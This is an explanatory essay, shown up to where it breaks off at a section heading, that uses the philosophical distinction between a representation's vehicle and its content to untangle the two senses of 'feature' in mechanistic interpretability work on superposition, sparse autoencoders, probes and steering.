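# Vehicle and content: the two meanings of "feature" in mechanistic interpretability

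## What a representation is, and what its vehicle and content are

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. They build most of their explanations out of what they call "features". The word has two meanings, and the sentence "the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can be read with either. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used to find this feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

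The feature in the sentence could be a pattern of activity inside the model, which a researcher can locate, measure and amplify. It could also be the appearance of the Golden Gate Bridge in the text or picture that the model is processing. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a post from the same week, uses both meanings within a few lines. It introduces features as concepts, including the bridge, and then describes a "specific combination of neurons" that becomes active at a mention or a picture of the bridge.

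Philosophers call the inner thing that represents something the vehicle of the representation, and what it stands for the content. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Williams (2024) recommended that interpretability researchers use both terms to clear up the confusion over "feature".

### A map, and a road that is not there

A representation is an internal state whose job in a system is to carry information about something, so that the system can act on that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same definition, and adds that machine-learning researchers sometimes use the word more loosely, for any pattern of activity in the middle of a network, whether or not it has such a job.

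A paper map guides a hiker much as an internal representation would, but its vehicle and content are easier to see. The vehicle is the ink, which forms lines of a certain width and colour at certain places on the sheet. The content is what the ink represents about the territory, for instance that a road runs from the village to the river. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for behaviour. The ink fits this description because it reflects light into the hiker's eye, which starts the chain of events that ends with her turning left. The content helps explain why turning left was sensible.

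Suppose the mapmaker drew a road where there is only a bog. The line still has a content, that a road runs here, but the content is false. This is misrepresentation, in which a vehicle represents something as being so when it is not. Because misrepresentation is possible, the content of a line can't simply be whatever lies at the matching spot on the ground. If it were, this line would correctly represent the bog, and no map could ever be wrong.

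The false road also shows why the definition includes a job. A coffee stain on the map may look just like a lake, but it misrepresents nothing because it doesn't have the job of carrying information about lakes. The mapmaker's intentions determine which marks have a job and what that job is. Nobody draws the vehicles in a neural network on purpose, so something else must determine their jobs. Philosophers call an account of what determines them a theory of content.

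Format is the way a system of vehicles is organised to carry contents. On a map drawn to scale, distances between marks stand for distances on the ground. A table of mileages between villages can carry much of the same information in rows of digits, but the position of an entry on the page does not correspond to anything about the land. A local who recites the route aloud uses a third format. All three can carry the content that the village is two miles from the river.

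### The rule philosophers drew

The word "red" can be printed in black or blue, or spoken aloud, and still mean red. Either the vehicle or the content of a representation can have a property that the other lacks.

A vehicle need not have the properties that its content represents. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne illustrate this rule with a man who shouts "softly, on tiptoe" at the top of his voice, and with gigantic pictures of microscopic objects. Their main subject is time, where people break the rule without noticing. In January 1815, British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium, because the news had not crossed the ocean. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a commander in Calcutta who hears of the defeat on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40. If he went by the order of arrival, he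 would put the battle before the treaty, but the dates written in the letters let him correct the order. The day a letter arrives is a property of the vehicle, and the date written in it is part of the content. They argued that the brain can likewise represent A as coming before B even if the neural event that represents B happens first.

In *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth*, Millikan (1991) describes her small daughter waking in Millikan's bed and announcing, "I saw your dream!" The child apparently thought the dream was her mother's because it had taken place in her mother's bed. Millikan accuses the logician Gottlob Frege of a much subtler form of this mistake. Put "very crudely", she says, he confused sameness in the vehicle with a representation of sameness. She compares this with Kant's suggestion that Hume had mistaken a succession of representations for a representation of succession.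 Similarly, if the same vehicle in a network becomes active for two different inputs, it does not follow that the network represents the two inputs as being the same.

By 1998 the distinction was familiar enough that Hurley's *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism* opened by saying "we all know about" it, citing Dennett and Millikan. Hurley warned against inferring properties of the vehicle from properties of the content, or the reverse, and applied this rule to an argument about neural networks. The contents of thoughts have parts that recombine. For example, anyone who can think that Ann trusts Bob can also think that Bob trusts Ann. Some philosophers inferred that the brain states behind such thoughts must also have recombinable parts, like the words of a sentence, and that a plain neural network could therefore only mimic thinking. To Hurley, this looked like reading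 the structure of the content into the vehicle. She held that whether vehicles have sentence-like parts is an empirical question. She also left open whether vehicles must be inside the head, since the vehicle of geometrical reasoning might include pen and paper.

A vehicle need not share properties with its content, but it can. A printer can set the word "red" in red ink, and distances on a scale map are proportional to distances on the ground, which is why mapmakers choose that format. So we can't infer the properties of the content from those of the vehicle alone, or the reverse. Evidence that the two match in a particular case has to come from examining both.

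### Where the vehicles in a neural network could be

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. One can picture this vector as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

A neuron is one entry on the list, and so one axis of the space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves the word for layers where the network's design makes individual entries special. Most often an activation function does this, by applying a simple operation to each entry separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

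A direction is a line through activation space. Each neuron has its own direction, along one of the axes, but infinitely many other directions involve many neurons. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction is a number that measures how far the vector extends along that line. One computes it by multiplying the activation vector, entry by entry, by a vector of length 1 along the direction and adding up the results.

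The idea that a network might spread a concept over many units dates back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 papers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks encode the variables they use as directions in activation space, so that the projection on a direction gives the variable's value. Some well-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are activation vectors for single words. As Elhage and colleagues recount, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" leads to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

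One tool for finding and testing candidate vehicles is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given property from activation vectors, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Looking back on the many probing studies of 2016 to 2019, Barez and colleagues warn that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from presence alone.

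Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to name the property in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its first half turns the activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its second half multiplies each nonzero number by the matching direction and adds the results. Training pushes this sum towards the original vector.

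A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation. *Methodological disaster zone* calls each latent's direction a "candidate" for a direction that the network uses, and the method alone can establish little more than that. This is also why Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, in *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, wants people to say "SAE latent" instead of "feature". He separates three questions: whether a network has a representation of numbers, what format that representation has, and whether some latent in some SAE captures it well.

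The Golden Gate Bridge "feature" of Claude 3 Sonnet is a latent in this sense. Its name is a guess at its content, based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this latent is active.

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Steering adds some amount of a direction to the activation vector, and ablation removes that direction from it. When Anthropic steered Claude with the bridge latent, its answers began to turn to the bridge whatever the question. Interventions act on vehicles, in this case Claude's activations, and not on the bridge itself.

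### Five variables in two dimensions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network can store more variables than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with very small networks. If every variable needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with two neurons would have room for only two variables.

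Their network takes a list of variables x, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to get the original back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one variable. The second line uses the same directions to read the variables out. It projects h onto each direction, adds a constant bias b, and applies the ReLU. The training data are synthetic, and each variable is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the variables the experimenters marked as important.

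Elhage and colleagues tried this with five variables and two dimensions. When the variables were nearly always nonzero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When most variables were zero most of the time, it stored more than two. A network without the ReLU never stored more variables than it had dimensions. In their runs with 20 variables and five dimensions, it stored only the five most important, however rarely the variables were nonzero.

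Five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, so neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If variable 1 is 1 and the others are zero, the activation vector lies exactly along direction 1. Its projection is 1 on direction 1, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on the neighbouring directions 2 and 5, and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) on the far directions 3 and 4. The 0.31s are interference, nonzero values for variables that are zero. A bias of −0.31 reduces them to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other two rows show what happens when two variables are on together.

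| Variables at value 1 | Projections on directions 1 to 5 | After the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The recovery is imperfect even in the first row, where a value of 1 comes out as 0.69, and a lone variable at 0.3 would come out as 0. The error is much worse in the third row, where variables 1 and 3 are on but the output has only variable 2 on. A better readout would not help, because the arrows for 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that lies exactly along direction 2. This puts the layer in the same state as if variable 2 alone had the value 0.62.

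Suppose variable 1 stands for the colour red, variable 2 for a left-facing curve and variable 3 for a dog's snout, three of Elhage and colleagues' examples of what a vision network might detect. Activity along direction 2 then has the function of representing curves. A red picture with a dog's snout in it activates direction 2 even though there is no curve. This is misrepresentation, like the false road on the map, and it is a by-product of the storage scheme. How much it matters depends on how often variables are nonzero together. If each of the five is nonzero in half of all inputs, two or more are nonzero in 81 per cent of inputs. If each is nonzero in one input out of twenty, the figure is about 2 per cent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when the variables are sparse.

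In this arrangement, the direction for red is closer to the direction for curves than to the one for snouts. If the five variables are equally important and vary independently, nothing in the data favours that order around the circle over any other, so the closeness of the two vehicles carries no information about whether their contents, red and curves, are alike.

### Changing one side at a time

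Because the example is so small, one can hold the contents still and change the vehicles, and then do the reverse.

First, suppose we rotate all five directions by 30 degrees, and the readout with them. When variable 1 is 1, the activations of the two neurons change from 1 and 0 to 0.87 and 0.5, so a researcher who had labelled the first neuron "red" would need to revise the label. Yet the output is the same for every input, because projections depend only on the angles between the directions, which the rotation preserves. In symbols, if R is the rotation, then (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. The rotation changes the vehicles without changing the contents. Elhage and colleagues make the general point about word embeddings, where applying any invertible transformation to the embedding and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model with quite different axes. This works only if nothing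 acts on the two hidden numbers separately. If there were a ReLU between them and the readout, a rotation would generally change what the network does.

The content can also change while the directions stay the same. Suppose the third variable in a second dataset records whether a picture contains a wheel instead of a dog's snout, and wheels occur exactly as often as snouts did, in the same combinations with everything else. The lists of numbers used for training are then the same, so training from the same starting point produces identical weights. Direction 3 is still at 144 degrees from direction 1 and becomes active to the same degree on each list, but in the second network it represents wheels instead of snouts.

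Nobody could tell which network was which from their weights and activations alone. Philosophers have long argued about externalism, the view that the contents of a mind depend in this way on its surroundings. Hurley observed that arguments on both sides typically assume one could duplicate the internal states exactly while changing the world around them. Doing so with people is a thought experiment, but anyone can do it in an afternoon with a network this small.

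## What interpretability papers have meant by "feature"

The network trained on snouts and the network trained on wheels have identical weights. If "feature" means the vehicle, they have the same five features, but if it means the content, they share four and each has one that the other lacks.

Readers can usually tell which meaning an author intends from how the author describes the feature. A feature that is present in the data or absent from it is a content, such as whiskers, which a set of photographs can contain or lack. A feature that points in some direction, has weights attached to it or stops activating halfway through training is a vehicle. Interpretability researchers describe features in both ways, often on the same page.

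### Input variables

In machine learning generally, a feature is an input variable, one of the numbers that describe an example. A model that predicts heart disease might use age, blood pressure and cholesterol as features. An image classifier's input variables are pixels, and a language model's are tokens, which are words or word fragments.

Interpretability researchers still use the word this way too. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues write of "input features" when describing attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input influences the output. A saliency map, for instance, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive a classifier's answer is to each pixel. The map may highlight the area around a cat's whiskers, but it doesn't show whether or how the network represents whiskers. Input variables are outside the hidden layers, as contents usually are, but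 unlike the contents that interpretability researchers hope to find, they don't need to be discovered.

In their next paragraph, Barez and colleagues apply the same methods to hidden layers and write of "features at different layers". This is a natural step, because each layer's activation vector is the input to the next. It may be how "feature" came to be used for things inside the network, though that is only a guess.

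### Detectors and what they detect

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, features are "connected by weights" to form circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks. These features are vehicles, because weights can connect neurons but not the curves and circles in a photograph. The essay's examples of features in early layers are "edge or curve detectors", which are also vehicles.

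Elsewhere in the essay, features are contents and belong to the things in the photographs. Some neurons respond to "dog related features, including heads". The curve detectors in a family detect "the same curve feature" at different angles. One neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues deny that it detects "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars.

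A sentence by Olah and colleagues about InceptionV1 needs both meanings of "feature" at once. A neuron in one of the model's middle layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, they write, the network "spreads its car feature over a number of neurons", most of which seem to be mainly dog detectors. "Feature" has to mean the content here, because the two layers share only the content, and the vehicle changes from a single neuron to a pattern across many. It also has to mean the vehicle, because only a vehicle can be spread over neurons.

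The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which is a rule that assigns one number to every possible input. It adds that in the essay features are directions, and often single neurons. The two statements are compatible, because projecting onto a direction gives one number for each input, but they are not equivalent. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1 and also in AlexNet, an older image classifier. These might compute nearly the same function, and the two networks would then have almost the same feature under the first definition. But the directions are in different activation spaces, so they can at most be analogous.

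For the most part, though, the glossary keeps the two sides apart. It describes a meaningful feature as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", so the vehicle is the feature and the content is the property. Olah and colleagues also put most of their evidence into a question that only makes sense on this reading, which is whether curve detectors really detect curves. They give seven arguments that they do:

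- When they optimised an image to activate one of these neurons, curves appeared in it.
- The photographs that activated the neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle.
- It responded as expected to artificial images of curves, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the next member of its family took over.
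- The weights leading into the neuron looked like a method for piecing a curve together from shorter segments.
- Neurons in later layers used it to detect circles and spirals.
- They set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

They accept that the neurons might also respond to a rare second kind of image. If a curve detector's content were part of what made it a feature, they would not have needed to argue that it detects curves.

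### Three definitions and a notation

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah also co-wrote two years later, uses "feature" for what a neuron responds to, whereas *Zoom In* had used it for the thing that responds. In the glossary of *Zoom In*, a feature can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and the example is the neuron for cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues instead call neurons polysemantic, because they respond to "several unrelated features". The older usage allows some features to be messy, while on the newer one features are clean and the question is why they don't line up with neurons.

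Elhage and colleagues found a satisfactory definition hard to come by, and they considered three.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, and it doesn't separate vehicle from content. The function that gives 1 for every photograph with a cat in it and 0 for every other photograph exists whether or not a network computes it, so it looks like a content. But any neuron's activation is also a function of the input, even if the neuron responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues objected instead that the definition lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features, yet all four are functions of the input.

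Another candidate defines features as the presence in the input of concepts that people can understand. This definition concerns content and does not mention networks. The paper objects that people may not understand everything a network detects. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relied on an important chemical structure that was new to chemists, the paper would still count that structure as a feature.

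When writing the paper, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron". These properties are contents too, but which ones qualify depends on a fact about vehicles. Curves qualify because vision models reliably develop curve detectors. A property that shows up only in polysemantic neurons today also qualifies if a large enough network would give it a neuron of its own. The neuron therefore need not exist in the network under study, or in any network yet built. Elhage and colleagues call the definition "slightly circular" and say they are not overly attached to it.

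Under this definition, a network can fail to represent a feature. When the inputs were dense, the toy network with five variables and two dimensions represented only two of the variables, and the paper describes the other three features as "not embedded". That description would be contradictory if features were vehicles, because a feature could not then exist without a vehicle.

The paper uses separate symbols throughout for a feature and the direction that represents it. Feature i is f_i, its direction is W_i, and a third symbol stands for the feature's value on a given input. The layer multiplies each W_i by that value and sums the results. In the toy network, a "feature" is an element x_i of the input list, and its direction is column W_i of the weight matrix. Rotating the directions changes every W_i but leaves every x_i unchanged.

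The same separation explains the paper's remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. Suppose a layer stores the area of a square along some direction, so that doubling the area doubles the projection. The layer represents area linearly. It also carries information about the square's side length, but not linearly, because doubling the length quadruples the projection. The two descriptions differ only in the content they assign to the same vehicle.

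The paper's prose is looser. The section headed "Features as Directions" opens with the claim that directions represent features, which is different from saying that features are directions. When Elhage and colleagues measure how much a variable shares its dimension with others, they ask whether the feature is "orthogonal to other features", but the calculation uses the columns of W. They also report that superposition arranges features into triangles and pentagons, although only the directions that represent things like the colour red, a curve or a dog's snout can be corners of a pentagon.

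This shorthand does little harm in a toy network. Each x_i has exactly one column W_i, so a reader can turn a statement about either into a statement about the other. The experimenters also know every x_i, because they generated the data. Researchers studying a trained language model have its activations but no list of the contents it represents.

Other papers have kept the content sense when stating the superposition hypothesis. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes superposition as "encoding features in overlapping combinations of neurons". Here a feature is the content that the network encodes, and the combination of neurons is its vehicle.

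### From latent to feature to label

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model. They first use "feature" in the content sense, writing that superposition lets a network represent more "features" of the data than it has neurons. In the next sentence, they suggest viewing each feature as a vector over the neurons. Later, they write of the basic meaningful directions in activation space, "We call these directions features".

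They then break up each activation vector x as follows:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, which the first half of the SAE computes. The sum resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where each term was also a value multiplied by a direction, but in that paper f_i named the content, and here no symbol does. The experimenters supplied the contents in the toy network and the network learned the directions, whereas the SAE takes an activation vector from the language model and learns both the directions and how active each one is. Feature i is now a latent, and the researcher still has to find out what it represents, if anything.

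One sign of the change is that researchers can now choose how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons, and called the entries features in every case. But changing the size of the dictionary doesn't change how many properties the text has. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no side. They had found similar features in different models, though, which suggested to them that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

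In the paper, Bricken and colleagues still use the content sense to argue that a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. They imagine a dataset with four features, A to D. Exactly one is present each time, and each is followed by its own next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The four features are assumed to be equally common.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the next word perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three words in the rest. The average loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. This argument has four features and one neuron, so the features can't be directions.

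Researchers then name a latent after their guess at its content, as Templeton and colleagues did with the "Golden Gate Bridge feature". In that phrase, "Golden Gate Bridge" names a content, but "feature" had by then come to mean a vehicle. If they had called it a "Golden Gate Bridge detector", like the "curve detector" of Olah and colleagues, it would have been easier to ask whether the latent really detects the bridge.

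In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal research notes, three of Templeton's co-workers asked how well such labels fit. They distinguished specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. High specificity doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, since a latent might be active only on texts about the brain but inactive on most of them.

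To estimate sensitivity, they had a Claude model rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 short texts, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then checked whether the matching latent was active on the relevant texts. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give enough data. From the other three concepts, they concluded that the features "are not perfectly described by the loose concept we've associated with them". They also found some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic. Both measures compare a vehicle with a content, and the quoted conclusion would make no sense if the feature were the concept itself.

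Olah's own contribution to the notes corrects *Toy Models of Superposition*, though on a different point. He writes that its definition of a linear representation "conflates" the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour means that the vectors for several features add together, and that a more intense feature has a longer vector pointing the same way. He considers this the deeper property, and points out that a feature with several dimensions could have it too.

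Such a feature might form a curve in activation space, with each point on the curve standing for a different value. To tell it from a collection of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, Olah suggests checking whether the representation is continuous. If a network represented midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of continuity. The check compares the order of moments in time (content) with the order of points in activation space (vehicles). A feature in this note therefore has both a content and a vehicle, and Olah does not give them separate names.

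In another of the notes, the double meaning obscures an assumption. Olah asks how many features SAEs have yet to find. An SAE with 13 million latents had found some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and can answer questions about which streets meet. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, and suggests that there are therefore at least a hundred times as many features. He is counting contents, which gives the number of vehicles only if each content has its own vehicle. Claude might instead represent a coffee shop by combining vehicles for its street, trade and name. Olah may still be right about the number, but he would need evidence of how Claude represents coffee shops as well as evidence that it knows about them.

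Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers again described features joined into circuits, as *Zoom In* had, but with entries from learned dictionaries in place of neurons. Barez and colleagues class this work both with methods that identify the graph of computations behind a particular output token and with methods that explain a model's internals in ordinary language. The nodes of such a graph are vehicles, because they have causes and effects inside the model, and the descriptions attached to them are guesses at their contents.

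### Usage in 2026

The word's meaning has not settled since. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference. Their glossary lists four kinds of thing that "feature" can refer to: individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits. They describe all four as internal units on which a researcher can intervene, so all four are vehicles.

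The content sense appears even in this glossary. Just before the list, Joshi and colleagues say that "feature" in mechanistic interpretability usually means a meaningful "piece of information encoded in model activations", which describes a content. As evidence that "feature" is also used to mean a neuron, they quote a 2022 paper about when neurons "correspond to natural 'features' in the input". But "features" in that quotation refers to what the neurons correspond to in the input, rather than to the neurons themselves.

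Joshi and colleagues choose a strict vehicle sense for their own purposes, in which a feature is "simply a subspace". A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. Whether a feature means anything is then "an empirical question". Most features in this sense will be meaningless, since almost any plane through activation space is a feature, but people can call something a feature without claiming to know its content.

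Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) instead use "feature" for the content in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a study of why networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. They define a feature as a "pattern in the input data" that a layer encodes, such as curvature. They call the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it the feature vector.

Masip and colleagues have reason to distinguish the vectors from the patterns in the data, because they explain forgetting by changes in the vectors while the patterns stay the same. A vector can shrink, or it can rotate towards others and overlap with them more. They measure how much of the layer a feature has to itself by its allocated capacity, which is the fourth power of its vector's length divided by the sum of the squared dot products of that vector with every feature vector in the layer, including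 itself. A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of the five variables in the pentagon has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655), or 0.4, so the five together use exactly two dimensions.

A network can also forget when its vectors rotate without losing any capacity. Suppose later training turned all five directions in the pentagon by 72 degrees but left the readout unchanged. Every capacity would still be 0.4, but the layer would now store red along the direction that used to be for curves, so the network would output "curve" when given something red. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. Someone who identified features with directions would miss the damage, because they would find the same five features before and after.

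They don't always keep to their own terms. They write of "a 'yellow' feature" and give it φ, the symbol for a feature vector. They also write that "features absent from a new task receive no gradient pressure", which uses "features" in two senses. The word has to mean patterns in the data for features to be absent from a task, but vectors for them to receive gradient pressure, which is the push that training exerts on the network's numbers. The term "feature vector" also changes meaning between papers. In *Toy Models of Superposition* it is the name for x, the list of values that the variables take.

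Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also use the word for contents, but they define features as only those characteristics of the input that the network uses to form its output, such as the whiskers an image classifier uses to recognise a cat. They call a feature spurious if the network represents the characteristic but the representation never influences the output. Their hypothesis is that directions in a space of "centroids", rather than in activation space, represent features. The centroid for a given input is the gradient of the summed outputs of the network, or of part of it, with respect to the input to that network or part. The paper's subtitle, "Features as Directions Learned by Local Experts", instead uses "features" for the directions themselves.

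Barez and colleagues include both vehicle and content in their definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, that is associated with a concept. Its activation has to predict when the concept is present or expressed, and has to be causally relevant to it. For example, a direction that is a feature for the concept of blue should be active on the word "blue", and changing its activation should make the model's output more or less about blue things. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information recognisable in different contexts. The word "feature" refers to the vehicle, φ, but only while it has this relation to the content, c.

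One concept can then have several features. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures for refusal might exist elsewhere in the same model.

The survey does not always use "feature" as it defines it. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that SAEs extract "may be non-causal or illusory", although by their definition nothing non-causal is a feature. Their section on "Dead Features" is about latents that have stopped activating, and a latent that is never active can't predict the presence of anything. In both places "feature" means an SAE latent, as it did for Bricken and colleagues. Some researchers defend paired definitions of this kind, while Williams recommends separate words for the two meanings.

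The table lists a sample of these usages by date. Texts that use the word in both senses have more than one row.

| Source | Year | Wording | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | 2020 | "connected by weights" | Vehicle |
| Olah and colleagues | 2020 | "dog related features" | Content |
| Olah and colleagues | 2020 | "a scalar function of the input" | Both |
| Elhage and colleagues | 2022 | "properties of the input" | Content |
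| Elhage and colleagues | 2022 | "orthogonal to other features" | Vehicle |
| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | "'features' of the data" | Content |
| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | "We call these directions features" | Vehicle |
| Anthropic | 2024 | "Golden Gate Bridge feature" | Vehicle, named after a content |
| Masip and colleagues | 2026 | "pattern in the input data" | Content |
| Joshi and colleagues | 2026 | "simply a subspace" | Vehicle |
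| Walker and colleagues | 2026 | "characteristics the DN actively utilizes" (DN: deep network) | Content |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | "input features" | Input variable |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | "a geometric structure" associated with a concept | Both |

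## The case for separating the two meanings

Williams argued in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that researchers should stop using one word for both vehicle and content, and Williams and colleagues developed the argument a year later. They argue that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, which have different properties, so a sentence about a feature can be true of the vehicle and false of the content, or the reverse. They conclude that researchers should ask what a model represents separately from how the model represents it.

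### From one word to two questions

For the first step, Williams quotes Olah, Elhage and their colleagues using "feature" both ways. An experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 illustrates the second step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount that researchers at Anthropic asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas feature" became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

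The researchers suppressed a vehicle. Texas itself played no part in the model's computation. As Williams and colleagues describe it, vehicles act on one another and eventually produce behaviour, here the answer "Austin", while the content, Texas, lets us make sense of that chain of causes.

Separating the two meanings of "feature" matters most for sentences that are reasonable on both readings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own latents in Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose Enfield is one of the boroughs without a latent. "Claude has no Enfield feature" is then true if features are latents. If features are contents, the sentence means that Claude can't represent Enfield, and a reader would expect Claude to know nothing about the place. The claim that Claude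 can't represent Enfield is probably false, since a model can represent something for which an SAE has found no separate latent.

The fourth step divides the research questions. The examples that Williams and his co-authors give of questions about content are:

- whether a vision model represents dogs, or only fluffy-looking things
- whether language models represent causal information about real things, or only the syntax of words and how they are distributed in text
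- whether a model represents the states and properties of its users, and if so which ones

Their examples of questions about vehicles are:

- when vehicles line up with individual neurons, and when with other directions
- which layer of a network contains its curve detectors
- how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for whole facts
- which vehicle encodes a particular content, such as the language of the input

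Researchers can identify a feature's vehicle without knowing its content. Suppose they find a direction in a language model that becomes active whenever a character in a story drops a glass. They can measure its angle to every neuron in the layer and still not know whether it represents the fact that dropping a glass tends to break it, or only the fact that the word "broke" tends to come next. To find out, they would need stories that distinguish these possibilities, such as one where the glass lands on a pillow. Conversely, photographs of shaved dogs and fluffy slippers could provide evidence about whether a vision model represents dogs, even if nobody knows which neurons are involved.

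Questions about vehicle and content are easier to separate than the evidence needed to answer them. A direction is a vehicle only if its function is to represent something, so nobody can establish which layer contains the curve detectors without some evidence that they detect curves. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* claims only that the two questions "may require different methods".

### Methods that start from different ends

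Some methods for finding features already start from vehicles, and others from contents. Barez and colleagues list both sparse decomposition, which includes SAEs, and "readout-based" methods, which put activations into words, as ways to identify features. With an SAE, researchers get a direction and must then work out what it represents. Readouts give them the content first, so they still have to find the direction that carries it.

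As Šekrst and Geld point out, an SAE's training would be just as successful if none of its directions meant anything to a person. The labels come after training, and researchers test a label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text. A label can pass this test by naming something that merely accompanies the true content, but it may then fail on texts where the two don't occur together. Many latents have no label. According to Chalmers, just under half of the latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable when Claude interpreted them.

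With a probe, the researcher chooses the content first. In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then successfully trained a probe to detect from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile on e4, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile there. The content came from the researchers' knowledge of the game, and the probe helped them find a vehicle for it.

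A probe therefore can't find a content that nobody thought of. It also needs examples for which the researcher knows whether the property is present. These are easy to get for a board game, but much harder to get for most of what a language model reads.

The claim "we found a feature for X" therefore needs different checks depending on the method. With a probe, the researcher chooses X, and the main doubt is whether the network itself uses the direction. With an SAE, the same doubt applies, and X is also a guess about what the direction represents.

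### Putting activations into words

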